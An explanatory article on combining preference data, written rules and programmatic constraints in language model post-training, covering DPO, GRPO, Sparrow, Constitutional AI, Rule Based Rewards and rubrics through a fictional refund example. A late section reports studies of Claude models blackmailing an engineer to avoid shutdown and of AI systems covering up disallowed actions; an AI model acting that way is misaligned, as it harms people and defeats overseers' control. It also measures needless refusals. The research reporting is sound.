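# Combining preferences, written rules and logical constraints to steer language model behaviour

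## Preferences, written rules and logical constraints as training signals

Pretraining mainly teaches a language model to continue text, so a model given a question may answer it or may add more questions. Developers shape its behaviour in post-training by scoring sample answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. To produce the scores, people can compare answers and pick the better one, write requirements in ordinary language and have someone judge whether an answer meets them, or state a condition precisely enough for a program or logic solver to check. These signals fail in different cases, which is the main reason to combine them and also why they sometimes conflict.

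### A late refund

An imaginary shop accepts returns for 30 days and uses a language model as its customer assistant. A customer asks for a refund 41 days after buying a kettle. Answer A is warm and promises the refund. Answer B kindly explains that the return period is over and declines. Answer C also declines, but adds that the customer should have read the terms.

Annotators who see such answers side by side tend to prefer the warm, generous ones, and their choices make up the preference data. The shop also has a written rule, "do not blame the customer". Applying it takes judgement, which can come from a person or from a grader, a language model that judges whether an answer meets a rule. Finally, the shop has a logical constraint that an answer must not promise a refund if the purchase is older than 30 days, written as $\text{older than 30 days} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{promises refund}$.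 A checker, which is ordinary code with no model judgement in it, can test whether an answer meets this constraint.

| Answer | Preference | Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: warmly promises the refund | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B: declines kindly | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C: declines and blames the customer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The preference column holds the output of a reward model, which learns from preference data to score any answer. The scores have no fixed range. The other two columns hold 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. The shop presumably wants B, since it is the only answer that satisfies both the rule and the constraint, but A has a higher preference score.

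### What each signal expresses well and badly

Comparisons can capture qualities that nobody knows how to test for. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engaging story, which depends on creativity, pace and plot, none of which has a checkable definition. People also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer themselves.

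The weakness of a preference label is that it doesn't record why the annotator made the choice. An annotator who picks A over B may like the tone or the refund. If it was the tone, the policy should learn to refuse more warmly; if it was the refund, the policy will learn to give refunds the shop never authorised. The label is the same in both cases. Collecting more labels doesn't obviously help. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that nobody can feasibly summarise their collective effect, even when the developer publishes them. Some of the unrecorded reasons are written rules. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language and to look for enough comments in code. Those instructions shaped the choices, but someone who receives only the choices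 can't recover the instructions.

A written rule makes the reason for a judgement explicit, and a developer can change the target by editing a sentence instead of paying for new labels. But rules need interpretation, and reasonable people will disagree about whether an assistant that writes "We did mention the deadline in your confirmation email" is blaming the customer. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, measured this kind of disagreement by having two raters judge each of about a thousand dialogues. When raters judged whether the model had broken any of a list of specific harm rules, their agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For one general rule against harmful statements, it was 0.37. So specific wording helps, though 0.53 is still far from consensus. Specific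 rules also leave gaps. When participants probed the model against the general rule, at least 19 of 566 dialogues revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

Checking a logical constraint gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute per answer, but it covers little of the job. In the refund constraint, the date can be checked by subtraction. Whether the answer promises a refund depends on free text, and "I'm sure we can sort something out for you" is a hard case. The shop could search for keywords, but it would miss some promises. It could use a grader, but that would reintroduce judgement. Or it could allow refunds only through a structured command that code can read, though the assistant could still promise one in prose. Even a perfect checker would pass answer C or an empty reply. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types,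 describes much the same limit. It finds that checks of this kind are typically low in noise but work only where something outside the model can settle correctness.

### From choices to scores

Researchers treat the language model in training as a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. To train it on comparisons they usually turn the comparisons into scores first, and the standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

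$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the refund case, the gap between A and B is 1.5, so annotators should choose A about 82% of the time. The gap between A and C is 3, which gives 95%. Training a reward model does the reverse, inferring scores from recorded choices. For each recorded pair, training lowers $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

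The formula uses only the differences between scores, so 103, 101.5 and 100 would describe the annotators' preferences exactly as well as 3, 1.5 and 0. Answer C's zero therefore doesn't mean that the answer is worthless, whereas the zero under "Rule" does mean that the rule was broken. Adding the columns together would combine different kinds of numbers.

### The KL penalty and DPO

The obvious next step is to train the policy towards high scores. Left alone, this tends to end badly, because the policy drifts to answers unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this phase:

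$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

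This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and the preference score is the only reward. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A 79%, B 18% and C 4%. With $\beta = 3$, it gives them 51%, 31% and 19%. The heavier penalty limits how much probability A, the forbidden refund, gains, but A still becomes more likely than under the reference policy. The rude answer C also keeps more of its probability.

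Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the exact solution to drop the separate reward model. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy: $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs, known as DPO:

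$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

The square bracket measures how much more strongly the policy favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ than the reference policy does. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with the largest changes on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO accepts only pairs, so rules and constraints have to be expressed as pairs. To teach the model the 30-day limit, a developer has to supply a pair in which B is preferred to A.

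### GRPO and the advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, works from scores instead of pairs, and it doesn't mind where they come from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of PPO, the reinforcement learning method then standard for this job. PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO replaces that network with an average. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), something scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

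$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. Tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The KL penalty remains, but as a separate term in the loss, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

If A, B and C form one group and are scored only on preference, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training then reinforces A and discourages C, but does not reinforce B, the answer the shop wants. With the constraint scores alone, the advantages would be −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, so training would reinforce C as much as B.

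When scores are only ever 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation affects how much weight each prompt gets in training. If $k$ of the $G$ answers pass, the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. When all pass or all fail, it is zero and every score equals the mean. GRPO therefore learns nothing on that prompt from a constraint that the policy always satisfies or always breaks. For mixed groups, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division for giving extra weight to prompts where nearly every answer passes or nearly every answer fails. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division.

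*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards the GRPO update is proportional to $s$, the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by $s$, so its update is proportional to $s^2$. In a group of eight, a prompt with one passing answer therefore gets about 66% of the weight of an evenly split prompt under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Which weighting is better depends on how much a developer cares about rare violations.

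### Sparrow and Constitutional AI

Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model that Glaese and colleagues described in 2022, is an early example of training on both preferences and written rules. The team wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In one task, raters chose the best of several replies, and their choices were used to train preference reward models. In another, participants received a single rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then reported whether it had. These reports were used to train a rule reward model, which takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that the model broke that rule.

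Asking about rules one at a time also improved the classifier. The rule-by-rule model reached an AUC of 0.85 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) at detecting whether a dialogue broke any rule, compared with 0.77 for a general safety classifier trained on the same dialogues.

During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, after the team had normalised each with its own running mean and standard deviation. They also added small programmatic rewards for valid and concise replies, so all three kinds of signal were present, if the third only barely. When Sparrow answered users, it could also write eight candidate replies and keep the one with the highest value of

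$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{\text{pr}}}}{e^{R_{\text{pr}}} + e^{\overline{R}_{\text{pr}}}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The first factor is the Bradley-Terry probability that this reply beats an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule. Because of the $n$-th root, breaking one rule lowers the score much less than it would with a plain product. With 23 rules, a reply that almost certainly breaks one of them (probability 0.01 of following it) and follows the rest keeps 82% of its score.

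Training on preferences alone made raters like the replies much more, but it also made the model break more rules. Adding the rule score reduced violations, and the final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. It did not improve on every rule, and medical advice, legal advice and stereotypes stayed difficult. One explanation Glaese and colleagues suggest is that many of the preference raters had never done the rule task, and so "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses".

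A few months later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which instead uses written principles to produce the comparisons, so no rule score remains at the end. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful response, criticises its answer against a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. The criticism and rewriting happen four times per prompt. The developers then fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the rewrites and ordinary helpful answers.

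In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives both answers, along with one of 16 principles drawn at random, and estimates the probability that each is the better one. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these machine-made comparisons about harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a single preference model on both sets, and used it as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both. When overtrained, however, the model began to tell people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts.

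Sparrow's developers could look up which rule a reply had probably broken. With Constitutional AI, a reader can inspect the principles, but the final score is a single number, as opaque as any other preference score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. AI data is also far cheaper, at under a cent per comparison against a dollar or more for human data. Later work has returned to keeping the criteria separate, using rule-based rewards and rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an answer.

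### How much a bare choice carries

Adding other signals to a plain choice between two answers is hardly worthwhile if that choice already carries nearly all the useful information. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, the August 2026 survey, comes close to testing whether it does, using HelpSteer3, a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two.

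The survey analysis in *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* measures how well one annotator's response predicts the majority preference for that pair. A logistic regression makes the prediction from the choice alone, then with the strength of the preference added, and then with the written reasoning, which a frozen language encoder converts into 384 numbers. The drop in prediction error at each step, in bits, estimates the information added. The paper reports that the choice alone carries most of the information, and that strength and reasoning add only a modest amount. The reasoning is useful for other questions. It carries about 0.89 bits of information about how strongly the annotator felt, compared with roughly zero when the texts are shuffled among annotators.

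There are two reasons to read the main result narrowly. First, each annotator's choice is used to predict a majority vote that includes it. With three votes per pair, choices must match the majority at least two-thirds of the time on average, whatever the annotators think. Second, filtering had already removed most of the disagreement from the data. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed best and dropped any pair where those three still differed by more than two points. On a scale without a zero, annotators can then disagree about which answer is better only when one rates the first "slightly better" and another rates the second "slightly better".

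The estimator is also a problem, because a logistic regression can extract everything from a single yes-or-no value but probably only a fraction of what a written explanation contains. The figure for language is therefore better read as a lower bound. The survey seems too optimistic in arguing that, because it uses the same simple method for every signal, any error should push all the estimates in the same direction and preserve their order.

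The survey limits the claim to recovering a general direction of preference, and acknowledges that stylistic requirements and constraints need richer feedback. In the refund case, for example, if three annotators all choose A over B, any one annotator's choice predicts the majority perfectly, but the data don't include the 30-day limit.

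## Scoring answers against written rules alongside a preference reward

Sparrow learned to detect rule-breaking from thousands of human-annotated conversations. By 2024, language models could do much of that judging. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI system in which a grader checks each answer against written rules and the result is added to an ordinary preference reward during reinforcement learning. The models in the paper are long out of date, but the paper sets out every step and remains the clearest published account of the design.

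The team wanted to replace human comparisons because these had conveyed its safety guidelines poorly. In one experiment, annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help people in other countries. Constitutional AI avoids such human comparisons, but Mu and colleagues thought its general principles left the model too much discretion over what counts as harmful.

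### Propositions and the grader

OpenAI's example guidelines cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assign each kind of request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, meant for people in distress, also acknowledges how the person feels. The assistant should comply with all other requests, including those that only look dangerous, such as a request to classify hateful text.

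As with Sparrow, judgements were more accurate on narrow questions than on a single rating against the whole guidelines. Mu and colleagues therefore split the guidelines into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology" and "Uses language that is insulting". The grader reads the conversation, a description of the proposition and a few examples, and may reply only "yes" or "no". The system records the probability of "yes", so a doubtful case scores near 0.5. The shop from the refund example could use the propositions "promises a refund" and "blames the customer".

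The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and adjusted the grader's prompts to make its judgements match their labels as closely as possible. Average accuracy rose with the size of the grader, from 44%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 68%, 75% and 94%. Accuracy on individual propositions rose much less consistently. The second-smallest grader was right 94% of the time about whether an answer said it was unable to comply, compared with 29% for the next size up and 98% for the largest. A developer who changes graders would therefore have to test every proposition again.

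Rules then sort combinations of propositions into ranked classes. The paper's simplified version has three: ideal, less good and unacceptable. For the shop, B would be ideal, C less good and A unacceptable. The full system has five classes, including separate ones for illogical answers and for answers containing forbidden material. The system calculates each class's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescales the five results to add up to 1. The proposition and class probabilities together form the features of an answer. There are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the assistant should comply with.

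### Fitting the weights to the reward model

The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ its weight. Where Sparrow averaged its rule scores, Mu and colleagues learned the weights from ranked answers, and a language model wrote those too. For each of about 6,700 safety-related conversations, it produced four answers to order. If the right response was a hard refusal, the order was for one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one answer containing the forbidden material. Since the team knew what it had asked for, it knew the correct ranking without further human labelling.

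Fitting lowers a hinge loss over every pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \operatorname{mean}\,\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least 1.

The refund answers show why the weights depend on the reward model. A, B and C have preference scores of 3, 1.5 and 0, and the shop wants the order B, C, A. Suppose the grader gives "promises a refund" a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for the other two, and "blames the customer" 0.9 for C and 0 for the other two. If the shop guesses a weight of −1 for each proposition, A totals 2.1, B 1.4 and C −1, so the answer with the forbidden refund still ranks first. A weight of −5 for the refund proposition and 0 for the blame proposition gives totals of −1.5, 1 and −0.5, which puts the answers in the right order with sufficient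 gaps.

Blame gets a weight of zero in that solution because the reward model already gives C a low score. A fitted weight therefore reflects what the preference reward misses, and is a poor measure of how much the developer cares about the rule. It also suits only the reward model it was fitted to. If another model scored the same answers 30, 15 and 0, A would still beat B with the same weights, by 25.5 to 14.5. If the scores were 0.3, 0.15 and 0, the rule penalties would far outweigh the preference reward.

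A single prompt is far too little data. Weights of −4.4 and +0.55 also bring the loss to zero, but they reward the assistant for blaming the customer, because this helps raise C's score above A's. To rule out that solution, the shop would need other examples, such as pairs of refusals that differ only in blame. Fitting so few weights still doesn't require much data. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per response type were enough, and fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

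They also tried setting weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for one with forbidden content, then multiplied those weights by ten. A mid-sized policy needlessly refused about 6% of safe requests with the fitted weights, compared with 10% with the original hand-set weights and 12% with the larger ones. But the hand-set weights let through fewer unsafe answers, 4% with the original weights and 1% with the larger ones, compared with 5.5% for the fitted weights. Fitting gave a better balance by the paper's measure, though a developer who worries mainly about unsafe answers might prefer the larger hand-set weights.

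### Results

The main comparison used three models of about GPT-4's size. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second also on human safety labels, and the third on the helpfulness reward plus the rule score. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Not unsafe | Not needlessly refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
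| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights needless refusals and unsafe answers equally. Compared with using human safety data, using the rules lowered safety by about 3 points but reduced needless refusals by about 12 points. F1 was only 1.3 points higher than with helpfulness training alone, a difference that noise could explain given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

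A harder test separates the two models more clearly. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content 69% of the time and the rule-trained model 96%. Those answers were scored with the team's own propositions, which had also shaped the training. With Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, as the scorer, the figures were 86% and 95%. The improvement looks real, but it is 27 percentage points by the first measure and 9 by the second.

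Part of the improvement came from fine-tuning the policy on the ideal synthetic answers before reinforcement learning, rather than from the reward. In the mid-sized models, fine-tuning alone raised the share of safe answers from 85% to 89%, and the full method raised it to 94.5%.

### What gets lost when rules become preference labels

Developers can also distil rules into a reward model by labelling pairs of answers according to the rules and training the model on the labels. They then don't need to run a grader on every answer during reinforcement learning, but the policy learns only what the labelled pairs show about the rules.

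Mu and colleagues had this problem with their human-data baseline. The first version refused every safe request in the test set, so it had a perfect safety score. The annotators had detailed instructions, but nobody had specified how often the answers to a safe request should include a bad refusal. Only a third of the safe requests had one, and the data contained three times as many refusals labelled good as labelled bad. This safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set. The team corrected the data by adding refusals by hand, and the results in the table come from the corrected version. With a direct rule score, the gap in the data would have mattered less, because the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

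This is good evidence that distillation can go wrong, but it concerns human labels. The experiments include no reward model trained on the grader's own judgements, so they don't measure how much is lost through distillation alone.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, distilled safety rules into a reward model. For each pair of answers, they picked five of 100 rules, favouring those on which the two answers differed most and those most relevant to the prompt. They labelled the answer with the higher average score on the five as preferred. In January 2025 the resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, led the safety category of RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better of two answers.

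A large difference isn't necessarily important, though, and a plain average weights all five rules equally. Answer A might lose to B by a full point on the refund rule and beat it by 0.3 on each of four rules about tone. A would then be labelled the better answer by 0.2 points in total, and the reward model trained on that label would learn to score the forbidden refund higher.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

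Rule Based Rewards suit behaviour that a fixed set of propositions can describe. Mu and colleagues expected them to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay. Since 2025, a common solution has been for a language model to write new criteria for each prompt.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. A strong model saw each question with a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with about seven or eight criteria on average. In the simplest version, a grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, giving $c_j$ a value of 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

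$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, which describe a mistake to avoid, had a weight of 0.9. This design has no preference reward to rescale, but answers get no credit for qualities the rubric omits.

For the late refund, a rubric might list declining the refund as essential, avoiding blame as important, and suggesting an alternative, such as a warranty repair, as optional. If none of the three answers suggests an alternative, A scores 0.35, B 0.85 and C 0.5. If the three answers form a GRPO group, their advantages are −1.03, 1.35 and −0.32. Training would reinforce only B. Neither the preference scores nor the constraint achieved this alone.

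Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. They also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, although a single rating doesn't show how the grader weighed the criteria against each other. Compared with training on 1-to-10 ratings given without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so some of the larger gain may come from the test resembling the training.

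A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts helps to show where the improvement came from. A policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Letting the grader compare each answer with a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without a reference gave a similar 32.0%. A rubric written from the reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians. Rubrics and reference answers each seem to contribute, and a developer who already has good reference answers should expect rubrics to add about 4 points, much less than the headline figure.

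The weights mattered surprisingly little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, whereas keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing pitfalls can't easily predict which mistakes the policy will make. Model-written rubrics can also copy errors from their source. One published example gives credit for explaining how "immulcifiers" (presumably "emulsifiers") affect solubility, repeating an error in the question.

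In this method the models that write and apply the rubric don't improve during training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained both models on preference data, rewarding them when the grader's verdict matched the recorded choice. They report an average gain of 4.7% on tests of reward models. Rubrics are now also used for tasks with a checkable answer, where a pass-or-fail score gives no credit for sound reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining correctness checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone.

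### Checklists turned into preference pairs

Rubric scores can also supply the preference pairs for DPO. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made checklists of yes-or-no questions for 130,000 instructions from WildChat. When asked to derive a checklist directly from an instruction, a model tended to restate the instruction. They got better results by first generating answers of varying quality and then asking the model to list the ways an answer could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each.

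The policy then wrote two answers to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter grader scored both on every question 25 times, and the scores were averaged, with a small program contributing wherever code could settle the matter. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and used the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They compared the result with the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with versions trained on pairs from other sources:

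| Source of the preference pairs | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench measure whether answers meet detailed requirements. The FollowBench column gives the percentage of answers that meet every requirement. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a grader prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model.

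The comparison with the same grader is the most informative because it removes the checklist but keeps the large grader. Without the checklist, training made the policy slightly worse on all four tests. The comparison with reward models is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. Skywork, a leading preference reward model at the time, did better on both tests of general quality, and much better on AlpacaEval, while the checklist did better on specific requirements.

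Checklists were also a poor guide to safety. On RewardBench's safety category, they picked the better answer 71% of the time, compared with 93% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say the method is no substitute for safety training. A checklist derived from a harmful request will mostly describe how to fulfil it well. The shop would have a similar problem if its checklist came only from the customer's message, which asks for a refund and doesn't mention the 30-day limit. The method also takes a lot of compute, as grading the pairs took about four days on eight high-end GPUs.

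### Training on the reasons for a rule

Scoring an answer against a rule doesn't give the model the reason for the rule. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training older models in Anthropic's Claude family on the reasons makes them behave better in unfamiliar situations. Their tests put the model in a fictional dilemma where it has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three such scenarios.

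The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios, using a grader to keep only responses that avoided the unethical option. The rate fell only to 15%. They then collected new responses with extra instructions encouraging ethical reflection, and removed the instructions before training. These responses passed the same filter, but more of them explained why the model was declining. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%. A yes-or-no proposition such as "takes the unethical option" would give both sets of responses the same score, although one was far more useful for training.

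Even so, training on scenarios close to the test didn't carry over well to a broader set of audits. In a smaller dataset less similar to the test, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced a rate of about 1%, matching 85 million tokens of near-test scenarios, and the model scored better on the audits. The quality of the explanations was crucial. The rate was 19% without a final step in which a model rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely.

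Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, none of them written to resemble the tests. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they hadn't fully adopted the character the documents describe.

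Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging account seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training close to the test gave narrow results, and although their better methods reduced misbehaviour, they did not show that it would stay low everywhere. Anthropic has used those methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Lindsey still lists cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, among the things that Claude and other AI systems have done.

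None of these experiments directly compares explanatory documents with a rule-based reward, and the two serve different purposes. A document explaining why the shop has a 30-day limit might help the assistant handle a request that no proposition covers, such as a customer asking for store credit instead of a refund. The shop still needs a grader or a checker to detect whether the assistant has wrongly promised a refund in a particular answer.

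## Deriving rules from preference data, and where the two disagree

Sparrow's rules and OpenAI's propositions came from people who had decided what the model should do. A developer with preference data but no rules can instead look for rules that explain the annotators' choices. These rules may expose a bias before the policy learns it, or serve as a second training signal.

### Compressing choices into principles

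Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a compression problem. They look for a constitution, here a short list of written principles, from which a language model can reproduce a set of preference labels:

$$\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p(c)$ for the labels the model gives when it follows the constitution $c$. Agreement, also called reconstruction accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two match. Limiting the constitution to $n$ principles keeps it readable and makes it less likely to fit the quirks of individual pairs.

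Searching every possible list of principles is infeasible, so the algorithm builds one in five steps. A language model processes labelled pairs one at a time and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". A clustering algorithm groups similar proposals, and the method keeps one random principle from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither. Finally, the method discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keeps the $n$ principles with the largest margin of correct over incorrect labels.

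Suppose the shop's annotators prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. The principle "prefer the warmer answer" reproduces all three labels. The principles "grant what the customer asks for" and "do not blame the customer" together reproduce them too, since the first favours A over B, the second favours B over C, and both favour A over C. The two constitutions are equally accurate on these labels, but they would give different results for a curt answer that grants the refund. The shop's actual 30-day limit gets two pairs wrong and doesn't apply to the third, so the last step would discard it. The method recovers what the annotators rewarded, which may be the opposite of what the developer wants.

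High reconstruction accuracy can also come from the model rather than the principles, because a capable model often agrees with people without instructions. On 65 held-out pairs from AlpacaEval, GPT-4o matched the human labels slightly less often with a constitution than without one. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every label, so that the labels conflicted with the model's default preferences. A constitution then raised GPT-4o's agreement well above chance, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance. The GPT-4o result is better evidence that the principles carry information, though a reversed dataset is also unusually easy to describe.

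### Different models, different principles

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with six models on three sets of human preferences. A model prompted with a list of 30 principles reproduced 64.5% of held-out labels on average, where guessing would give 50%. A majority vote among the same principles reproduced 60.7%, down from 69.5% on the data used to choose the principles. The two procedures gave the same label only 73% of the time. A list of principles doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between them, so the model does that itself.

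Similarly accurate constitutions can also have little in common. On PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries, constitutions derived by DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reached 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy. DeepSeek's first ten principles included one favouring answers that express understanding of the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's included one favouring "practical cashflow management advice". At most one of these constitutions could fully explain why people chose as they did, and quite possibly neither does.

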